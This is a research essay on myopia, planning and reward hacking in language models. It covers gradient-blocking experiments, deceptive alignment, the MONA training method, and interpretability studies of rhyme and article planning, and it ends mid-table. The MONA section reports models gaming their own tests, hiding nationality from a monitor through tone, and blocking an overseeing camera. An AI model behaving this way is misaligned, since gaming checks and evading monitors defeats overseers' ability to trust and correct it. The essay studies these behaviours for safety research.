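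The meaning of a discount factor also depends on the step. If messages are 200 tokens long and the factor is 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of the current message has a weight of 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and a reward three messages away has a weight of about 0.002. With a factor of 0.99 per message, the reward three messages away has a weight of 0.97, and the equivalent factor per token is 0.99995. A discount factor of 0.99 can therefore describe an agent that hardly looks past its current message or one that plans a hundred messages ahead. A constant discount factor per token cannot reproduce per-message myopia, which gives full weight to the last token of a message and none to the first token of the next.

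### Three properties of pretrained models

Pretraining scores each next-token prediction separately, so people often call pretrained models myopic. They may mean that the model doesn't think ahead, that it gives no weight to later accuracy, or that it is consequence-blind, meaning that it chooses outputs without regard to how producing them affects later inputs. Pretraining works against the first two properties and favours consequence-blindness.

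Thinking ahead often helps a model predict the present token. After "The animal in the cage is", a model must choose probabilities for "a" and "an", and the right article depends on the animal's name. In a chess record, the best way to predict a strong player's next move may be to work out the opponent's replies. A model can do all this and still be myopic, if it looks ahead only to improve its prediction of the present token.

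The second property concerns sacrifices, where a model predicts the present token less well so that it can predict later ones better. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer computes a series of hidden states at each position in the text, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show what this means for training. The total loss is the sum of the losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ at the n positions. If θᵢ stands for the network's parameters as position i uses them, the gradient of the total loss is

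sum over i of [∇ℓᵢ + sum over j > i of ∇ℓⱼ], with each gradient taken with respect to θᵢ

The first term improves the prediction at position i. The others change the computation at position i to help later predictions. For example, interpretability experiments suggest that when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

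Online commenters on this argument added that a conflict arises only if the network has limited capacity. The loss is lowest when every next-token probability is correct, and by the chain rule those probabilities also give the best prediction of the whole text. A network with room for every useful computation would never have to give up accuracy on one token to gain it on another. But suppose a network has room for only one more feature at some position, and must use either one that lowers the loss at that position by 0.1 or one that lowers the loss at a later position by 0.5. Training on the total loss favours the second.

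In a toy model from the same discussion, one component turns an input into an internal representation, a second predicts y from that representation, and a third predicts z from the representation and y. The compromise can occur in the first component, because training adjusts it for both predictions. If that component is small, training may reduce accuracy on y to improve accuracy on z. The second component affects only the prediction of y, so training adjusts it for that prediction alone.

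Consequence-blindness arises because the training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change it. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the text. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times. The other time, a strange symbol follows it, and then the letter "a" repeated a hundred times. A model that selected outputs to make later text easy to predict would output the symbol after "this", since the rest would then be trivial to predict. This strategy fails in pretraining because raising the symbol's probability to one half would increase the loss by about 0.69 at each of the 9,999 other places, and the text after them would be no easier to predict.

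The result would be different if developers sampled the text from the model and rewarded the model for making it predictable. The symbol would add about 9.2 (−log of 1/10,000) to the total prediction error, but it would replace a hundred tokens that might otherwise add 3 each. This second procedure would train the model to steer towards predictable text. Pretraining does not work this way, though people sometimes argue that it has the same effect because it minimises prediction error.

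The argument weakens when the training data includes text by language models. A model may then treat the right prediction as linked to its own behaviour, even though the text is already fixed. One commenter objected that predicting another model's text involves no recursion, since the two models are distinct. Another suggested that someone who had to predict a clone of himself might find it easiest to consult his own mind. A consequence-blind model can still produce harmful output. If it predicts the words of a power-seeking person, it will write power-seeking text, and a harness may execute it.

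### What reinforcement learning changes

When reinforcement learning scores whole messages written by the model, a token that gets no reward of its own still becomes more probable if it tends to lead to a better ending. This removes consequence-blindness within the message. It applies especially to reasoning models, which developers train on the result of a long text the model writes for its own use.

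How far ahead training encourages a model to look depends on which later rewards count towards each action. If each message has its own score and no later reward counts towards it, training does not reward the model for influencing the next tool result or the user's next reply. If one score covers the whole episode, training favours any early message that makes a high score more likely, such as a useful question to the user or flattery that makes the user easier to please. Neither arrangement directly rewards effects on later episodes. But a model can still learn goals that extend beyond the period its rewards covered, so a myopic training objective does not guarantee a myopic model.

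### Experiments on pretrained and fine-tuned models

Researchers can measure how much a model prepares for later tokens by training a copy that has no incentive to do so. They block the gradients that pass through attention from later losses to earlier computation. Later positions can still attend to the earlier hidden states, but training no longer shapes those states to help predict later tokens.

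Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, informally tried this on four ordinary and four myopic transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. According to a 2023 account, blocking the gradients did little harm to the smallest model and more to the larger ones. The researchers published no figures and warned against treating the result as strong evidence.

Wu and colleagues used the same idea to compare two explanations of why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it may help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the present one. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the features that help with the present token also happen to help with later ones. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are the whole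 explanation, the gap should be close to zero.

The first experiment uses a task that requires preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is x unless the switch is on, which happens with probability p. Then the right answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. A small network can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at every position and store it. At p = 0.01, a stored value has about a 90% chance of never being needed, since 0.99^10 is about 0.90.

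The ordinary networks stored the sines anyway, which shows that transformers can learn to prepare for the future even when the preparation usually goes unused. A linear readout could recover the sines from their hidden states. At p = 0.01, the ordinary networks had an error of 0.096 and the myopic networks 1.10, while always answering zero gives 1.26. Across four values of p, the errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.096 for the ordinary networks and from 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic ones.

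On ordinary language, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, and 3.40 with myopic training, equivalent to about 30. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the reduction in loss from context, without any training to prepare for later tokens.

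Another comparison measured how much accuracy on the present token the ordinary model gives up to prepare for later ones. The researchers trained a network that received its earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so it could devote all its capacity to the present token. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, preparing for later tokens seems to reduce the model's accuracy on the present token very little.

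The gap increased with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. This agrees with the informal result from Conjecture. However, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing Pythia models instead of training them from scratch, so the myopic versions started with features that ordinary training had produced. The sequences were again 64 tokens long, which is too short to reveal preparation for something several paragraphs away. Even the largest model is very small by today's standards.

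Later work suggests that the distance depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's hidden states into a small set of codes and measures how much the codes reveal about later tokens. On text from a formal grammar, this information declined steadily with distance and mainly concerned the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, where a first move may depend on the whole route, it stayed comparatively high for more distant tokens. The measure shows that the information is present but can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

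A 2022 experiment looked for myopia in behaviour rather than in hidden states. Two researchers gave OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which are fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, more than 1,000 prompts with two options each. A typical prompt told the model to choose A or B with equal probability, where option A contained insults and false claims and option B was a friendly greeting. The letters are harmless, so the researchers reasoned that a model that avoided "A" must be anticipating the text that would follow. Three of the four InstructGPT models avoided the offensive option noticeably more than the original GPT-3 models did.

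The researchers later realised that this didn't establish non-myopia. The prompt already contains the offensive text next to the letter A, so a model could learn to avoid letters that stand near such text without anticipating anything. They proposed comparing prompts that require only a letter with prompts that also require the model to repeat the chosen option. They would count more steering in the second case as evidence of non-myopia.

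A commenter doubted that even this would settle the matter. A pure next-token predictor would also give "A" a low probability if its prompt described an assistant who never says anything offensive, because such an assistant would be unlikely to begin an offensive sentence. Fine-tuning might have the same effect as adding that description to every prompt. The models were also a poor test of reinforcement learning, since developers had made most of them by supervised training on examples that people rated highly. Showing that the steering is non-myopic would require evidence that the model chooses a worse present token for a later gain, which the test didn't measure.

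### The safety argument at different lengths

Safety researchers became interested in myopia mainly because of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers didn't intend. It behaves well during training so that the developers don't change those goals, then acts on them later. This requires giving up something now for a later gain. A myopic agent has no reason to make that trade if the gain comes after the current step, but it may well make it if the gain comes within the step.

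Per-episode myopia removes the motive to behave well in training for the sake of later deployment, if training and deployment are separate episodes. But an agent whose task takes many hours could still prepare something harmful in the first hour and carry it out in the last. Per-message myopia also rules this out, though one message can contain pages of reasoning and a script that does serious damage. Per-token myopia leaves little room for a scheme, but an agent that chose each token only for its immediate reward would rarely finish a useful command, unless that reward already reflected the token's later usefulness.

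One sceptic in the discussion of the steering test said that beam search, which generates text by keeping several promising continuations and picking the best one at the end, would remove most of the myopia within a sentence. But he found it hard to believe that this would make much difference to alignment, which suggests that the relevant unit is closer to a command or a task than to a token.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the idea of deceptive alignment, has argued that per-step myopia is easier to verify than per-episode myopia, because an inspector only has to detect whether the system optimises over several steps at all. For per-episode myopia, the inspector has to find out how far ahead the system optimises, and whether that extends past the end of the episode.

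This advantage shrinks as steps get longer. If a step is a message, the inspector will find optimisation over many tokens in any capable model and has to work out whether that optimisation stops at the end of the message, the same kind of problem as for an episode. If a step is a token, finding information about later tokens isn't enough to show that the model isn't myopic, because that information may only serve the present prediction. The inspector would have to find cases where the model makes its present prediction worse to improve later ones, as Wu and colleagues try to do with the myopia gap.

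An agent that values only the current step may still act as if it cared about the future. Suppose that at every step it can give up one point to give the next step three points. If it considers only what its action causes, it refuses, because it would lose a point now and gain nothing. But the same network faces the same choice at every step, so it may reason that whatever it does now, it also did one step earlier. It then expects a current total of 3 − 1 = 2 if it gives up the point and 0 if it refuses, so it gives up the point. Researchers call such cooperation without causal contact acausal trade.

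Uncertainty about its situation can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation whose operators will immediately give it 20 points for a sacrifice that costs one point. The expected gain is 0.1 · 20 − 1 = 1 point, so it makes the sacrifice even if it values only the current step. Like the absent-minded driver, it doesn't know where it is. Nobody has shown that language models reason this way, but these cases mean that valuing only the present step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how the agent makes decisions.

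### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns per-step myopia into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. For example, the agent might copy a file in one message and delete the copy in the next.

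Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow it. MONA adjusts the action in step i to increase only

(reward in step i) + (approval of the action in step i)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The training program cuts each run into one-step pieces before the update, so that later rewards can't affect earlier steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. For a language model, one step is typically a whole message.

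Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about incentives. In a causal diagram, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path leads from its action through that variable to a reward included in its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while under MONA this incentive is limited to the action's immediate result, reward and approval. The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action, but it has no incentive to prepare a trick for a later step.

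The resulting behaviour can still be far-sighted, because in MONA foresight comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from later rewards. If the approval equals the optimal value V∗ of the next state, then reward plus approval equals Q∗, and the best action for the myopic agent is also the best action for the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues prove this, and that approval based on an expert's value function leads to a policy at least as good as the expert's.

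The researchers tested the method in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem in one message and a solution in the next. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the solution depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the solution passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

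With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models had the same scores to learn from, and the result held over ten training runs for each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that prompt, it was too good at these problems to improve.

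In the second environment, the model's first task was to write a message summarising a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. In its second message, it accepted or rejected the loan based only on that summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

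The model with ordinary training scored above that limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model with ordinary training for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so its use of tone isn't good evidence that pressure from a monitor causes concealment.

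The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. The environment is simple enough for the researchers to vary how many steps ahead the training looks. The agent did what they intended with a horizon of one step and good approval, but it increasingly learned to block the camera as the horizon grew longer.

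The researchers also tested whether MONA changes the agent's incentives or only keeps it from discovering the trick. They started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA made it unlearn the blocking.

All these results depend on what the designer counts as one step. Suppose that in the programming task, the model gets 0.1 for writing thorough tests and 0.7 for the code that follows, or 0.1 for trivial tests and 1.0 for the code. If each message is a step, both kinds of test get the same reward, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial ones. If the two messages together form one step, the totals are 0.8 and 1.1, so the model is rewarded more for writing trivial tests. MONA would then be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on this task, even though the model, the messages and the scores hadn't changed.

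MONA can't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the second message, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep the step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than what the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. They suggest a turn of dialogue or a single web request as natural steps, but say a very capable agent may need much shorter ones.

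A variant of Camera Dropbox shows why this advice is hard to follow. The researchers made the boxes partly transparent, so the agent needed up to three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead training could look before the agent learned the trick. A designer who knew the length of the shortest trick could choose a safe horizon, but in practice nobody knows it, so the designer has to guess cautiously.

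The approval can also make the reward depend on later steps again. In the loan task, the researchers approved each summary according to the decision that a frozen copy of the model would make from it. Each update still covered only one step, but the reward for the first step now included the result of the second, so the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. If an overseer watched the whole episode and passed its total reward back as approval, this would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

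Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA offers no general guarantee against multi-step tricks, even with perfect optimisation. An agent could happen to take the first step of a trick because that step looks good in itself, and then exploit the opportunity it creates. They consider such accidental tricks much less dangerous than ones that training searches for. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, by constructing a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

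The method also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer would probably have given little approval to AlphaGo's "Move 37", which puzzled expert Go players before it proved brilliant. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examines MONA with learned approval. In the data released with the original work, the agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers. One estimates how likely an action is to belong to intended behaviour, the other how likely it is to belong to cheating, and the approval is the difference between the two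 estimates.

The best agent with this learned approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training. His runs had 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this one may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

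## Claims that a model plans

An agent plans when it chooses an earlier action for the sake of a later one. In the disk example, the agent lists the largest files so that it can delete one of them, which is a small plan if each tool call is an action. This definition requires at least two actions, so whether an agent plans depends on what counts as one action. When the model writes the deletion call, it outputs the word "delete" before the file name. If each token is an action, and the model picks "delete" because of the file it is about to name, it plans. If the whole message is one action, there is no earlier action inside it, so the model is only composing that action.

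Good behaviour alone seldom shows whether an agent plans, because an agent with accurate Q-values can act well without planning. Researchers therefore examine the network's internals and alter them. If an agent writes its plan down, they can also compare the plan with what the agent does next.

### Forward and backward planning

Latent planning takes place in a model's hidden states, not in readable text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for it. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to output that word or concept at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits.

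Their example of the difference between forward and backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the model is planning forward. It isn't planning backward, because it would write "is" whether or not it had planned "Austin". In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on "accountant", so both kinds of planning can occur.

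Only the second condition matches the ordinary idea of planning, which is choosing an earlier action for the sake of a later one. A model can meet the first if it only pre-caches information for later tokens. Latent planning is also possible in a model that is myopic at each token, because working out the upcoming noun helps the model predict the article before it.

Many studies treat a weaker result as evidence of planning: a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, can be trained to predict what the model will write later. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, even though this counting involves no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

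Hanna and Ameisen tested the second possibility with short children's stories. Each model had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and they used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals it would be. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect prediction, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced the hidden states at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, that animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the model's choice of animal changed at all in fewer than 30%.

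The words before the animal also showed no sign of preparation for it. One story continued with "a small, curious fox", where a cat or a squirrel would have fitted just as well. The failed replacement doesn't rule out planning completely, because the network could also have stored information about the animal at earlier tokens, which the researchers didn't change. But it shows that a successful probe is weak evidence of what causes the output.

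### Articles and verbs

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find causes. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is an additional network that reproduces a block of neurons' output using many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often name what each one responds to. Researchers can then trace which features strengthen which others, and can change a feature's value while the model runs.

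They studied five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In each of three tasks, a small word has to agree with a word that comes after it:

| Task | Example | Prompts | Results for the less common word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is", then "an" (accountant) | 458 | "an": never chosen at 0.6B and 1.7B, increasingly at 4B and 8B, above 80% at 14B |
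| is / are | 5 dogs, of which 4 left, so now there "is" (1) | 360 | "is": mostly missed below 8B, always right from 8B |
| el / la | A Spanish description of an octopus, then "el" (pulpo) | 411 | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

The last column gives recall, which is how often the model chose a word when the prompt required it. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the prompts in the first task. Hanna and Ameisen say that only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeed consistently. But the 8B model made no mistakes on the verb task, so the size required depends on the task.

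In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article, and strengthened other features that promoted "an". To test whether these planning features affected the choice of article, the researchers set them to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly. This lowered the probability of the right article, but only when that article was "an". On prompts that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

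When the right article was "a", neither change had much effect. The models apparently write "a" by default and need the noun only to write "an". So even within one task, there is evidence that a model plans when it writes "an" but hardly any when it writes "a". In the Spanish task, the interventions had little effect with either article, because few planning features were active.

The feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, since the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, and multiplying the features now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features that select the article.

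A small experiment with ten Chinese sentences supports the same conclusion. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "two loaves of bread". When the planning features of one sentence were replaced with those of another, the smallest model switched to the measure word for the new noun in about 20% of cases, and the largest in 52%.

### Whether "an accountant" is one unit

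Hanna and Ameisen raise an objection to their interpretation. The network might treat "an accountant" as a single item that takes several tokens, like "backup" when the model writes it as "back" and "up". Writing "an" would then be the first part of one choice and would not involve planning. They reply that models also produce the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", where a single stored item is much less plausible.

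The reply doesn't quite settle the matter, because the network wouldn't have to store the whole phrase. Only "is" and "1" need to go together, and "there is 1" is a common sequence. The researchers' follow-up test provides better evidence. It gave each model the wrong verb and checked the number that followed. If the model had fixed the number in advance as a goal, it should keep that number despite the wrong verb, but if verb and number formed one unit, the number should change with the verb.

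The smaller models, up to 8B, kept the right number almost every time, even when this produced ungrammatical phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models often changed the number to fit the verb, and after a wrong "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was. The result for these two models is compatible with a single unit. It is also compatible with planning in a model more sensitive to grammar, since in ordinary text an "is" at that point strongly suggests "1" will follow. Hanna and Ameisen leave the cause open.

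The best support for the reply comes from the 8B model. It always produced the right verb, so the verb depended on the upcoming number, but the number did not depend on the verb.

Two results from the article task count against the idea that models store the article and noun as a single unit. When given the wrong article, the most accurate models still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". When the researchers strengthened the planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" directly before it. If the two words were stored as one phrase, the article should have appeared as well. The models therefore seem to represent the article and noun at least partly separately, although the planning covers only two neighbouring words. If a whole message is one action, such planning, even if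 clearly shown, is part of how the model produces that action.

### Rhymes

A rhyming couplet is a harder test, because the rhyme comes several words after the second line starts. A model could choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it first and write the line to fit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different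 line ending in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token.

They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of these lines clearly lead up to that word. For example, a line about boxes of books became "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". Others, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", do little to prepare for the ending. The 70% figure therefore measures forward planning, while the evidence for backward planning comes from individual examples.

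Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some of the features. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often the model uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. They gave the models 985 first lines on 43 topics and had them write a rhyming second line for each. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and at least a matching vowel about 80% of the time. It usually began the second line with little planning for how it would end. Features that mark an approaching line end then made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

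To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the resulting lines and had the model fill it in under the same intervention. If the model had worded these lines to lead to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after them than after the original lines. It was about equally likely after both, so the changed words had not helped set up the new rhyme.

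The researchers found signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, features for a word such as "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features of this kind in ordinary stories, the word appeared in coherent text, with the preceding words changed to suit it, in about 10% of the 14B model's outputs.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model stores the coming rhyme and whether it uses that information. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the hidden states at the line break, on average about eight tokens before the rhyming word. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the models don't carry such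 information everywhere.

To find out whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden state at the line break from one run into the other and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected 63% of outputs at the most effective layer (95% interval: 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in any other model, even where the probe had found the rhyme.

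Copying the hidden state at the last word of the first line did redirect the outputs of most of the other models. These models evidently use the information at that word when they produce the rhyme, which agrees with the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen describe for Qwen-3. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, account for most of this transfer. Changing only what these five heads carried to the line break redirected 57% of outputs.

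The estimate for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of lines, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A different intervention, tested on far more prompts, redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes, so the effect is fairly well established. However, Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, which tests forward planning. Their listed prompts also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which left the model less room to prepare for the ending. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku has been observed to adjust the structure of a line to fit a planned rhyme.

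The difference could come from the models or from the methods, since nobody has applied the same tests to all the models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing gives a model little reason to plan backwards, because a wrong article has no effect on the text that follows. Reinforcement learning may give it more reason, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Their experiments don't test this explanation, and neither do Ma and Rui's.

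### Paragraphs

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning further ahead, but uses a weaker definition of it. Under this definition, a model plans at a given scale if its hidden states reveal content at that scale before the model writes it. The paper examines the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B at the blank line between paragraphs of text the model wrote. One method puts these states into a fresh copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and lets the copy write. The other trains a simple map from the states to a numerical code, which a separate model turns into text.

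The researchers scored each result by its similarity to the real next paragraph. A paragraph regenerated from the full text scored 0.82, the trained map 0.55 and the fresh copy 0.43. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, and an empty prompt gave 0.20. Decoding the hidden states therefore gives about as much information about the next paragraph as seeing its first five tokens. The trained map identified at least the general subject in 76% of cases but seldom recovered details. Decoding an outline of the whole text from its beginning worked even less well.

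In Gemma-2-9B, the topic of the next paragraph appeared only at the paragraph break. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the model mostly deals with one paragraph at a time.

The first method comes closer to showing a cause than an ordinary probe does, because the fresh copy writes from the hidden states alone. But when the model writes the original text, it can also use all the earlier text, so it may not rely on those states. The empty prompt is also a weak baseline, since any trace of the text's overall topic would help to beat it. None of the experiments tests whether one paragraph prepares for the next, so they leave open whether the model does what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning.

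### From reasoning to a move

Agents often reason in writing before they act, so researchers can follow how a choice develops. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the model gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received a text drawing of the grid and a note of whether it had the key, then reasoned and output one of four moves. It never saw its earlier moves or reasoning, so it had to work out any plan for the route again at every step.

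To find out when a move becomes fixed, the researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose a move. They considered a move committed from the earliest point after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The median point of commitment was 49% of the way through.

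In 753 of these decisions, the researchers could identify where the model first stated its move in its reasoning. The forced choices had settled before that statement in 99.87% of them, by a median of 523 tokens. The probabilities rose in nearly the same way when the researchers counted only points before the first mention of a move as a decision, so the model was not just repeating what it had already written.

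Commitment in this sense can be identified only in hindsight, because the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and nothing marked the last change as final. A forced choice also shows what the model would do if it had to stop at that point, not whether it has decided to ignore further reasoning.

The experiments with edited text give stronger evidence of what determines the move. One experiment combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that grid. Another experiment added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5%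 of cases even at 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing hidden states had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing all the hidden states for roughly the last twelve tokens of the reasoning redirected 20.8%. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that other edits might work better. Still, the model seems to depend heavily on the reasoning it has already written. This resembles the couplet results, where most models used the rhyme word again rather than a plan stored at the line break.

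The belief-action gap in the title measures something else, namely how well the move fits the model's own apparent beliefs and preferences. The researchers used probes to estimate a probability for each possible state of the grid. They then inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each state. Writing g for these values,

gap = max over moves a of E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the chosen move)]

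where the averages are over the estimated probabilities. If moving right leads to an average value of 0.9 and moving up to 0.5, an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Meanwhile, the probes became less accurate. They identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Better knowledge of the position is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller gap.

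The inferred values are a weak part of this measurement. They predicted the model's moves 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted separate values for before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap may come from the change of measure. The commitment results don't depend on these estimates and are more reliable.

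Okcu and colleagues measured what happens within one message. Planning across the whole grid would mean going to the key because the agent needs it for the door. Reaching the goal alone wouldn't show this, since accurate Q-values would produce the same moves.

### Stated plans and tool calls

An agent can also write out a plan for many calls before it starts. In the disk example, it might write that it will check the newer backup and then delete the old one. By analogy with the two conditions for latent planning, the stated plan has to contribute to the deletion, and the agent has to make the check because the deletion comes later. If someone edited the plan to say that the agent will delete old downloads instead of the old backup, a planning agent should also drop the check.

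Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents carry out such plans in order. They used three recent open models on ALFWorld, on two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model first wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it worked step by step. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the program could check appeared in the stated order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

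The share of runs that passed varied widely:

| Tasks | Runs that kept the stated order, by model |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% |
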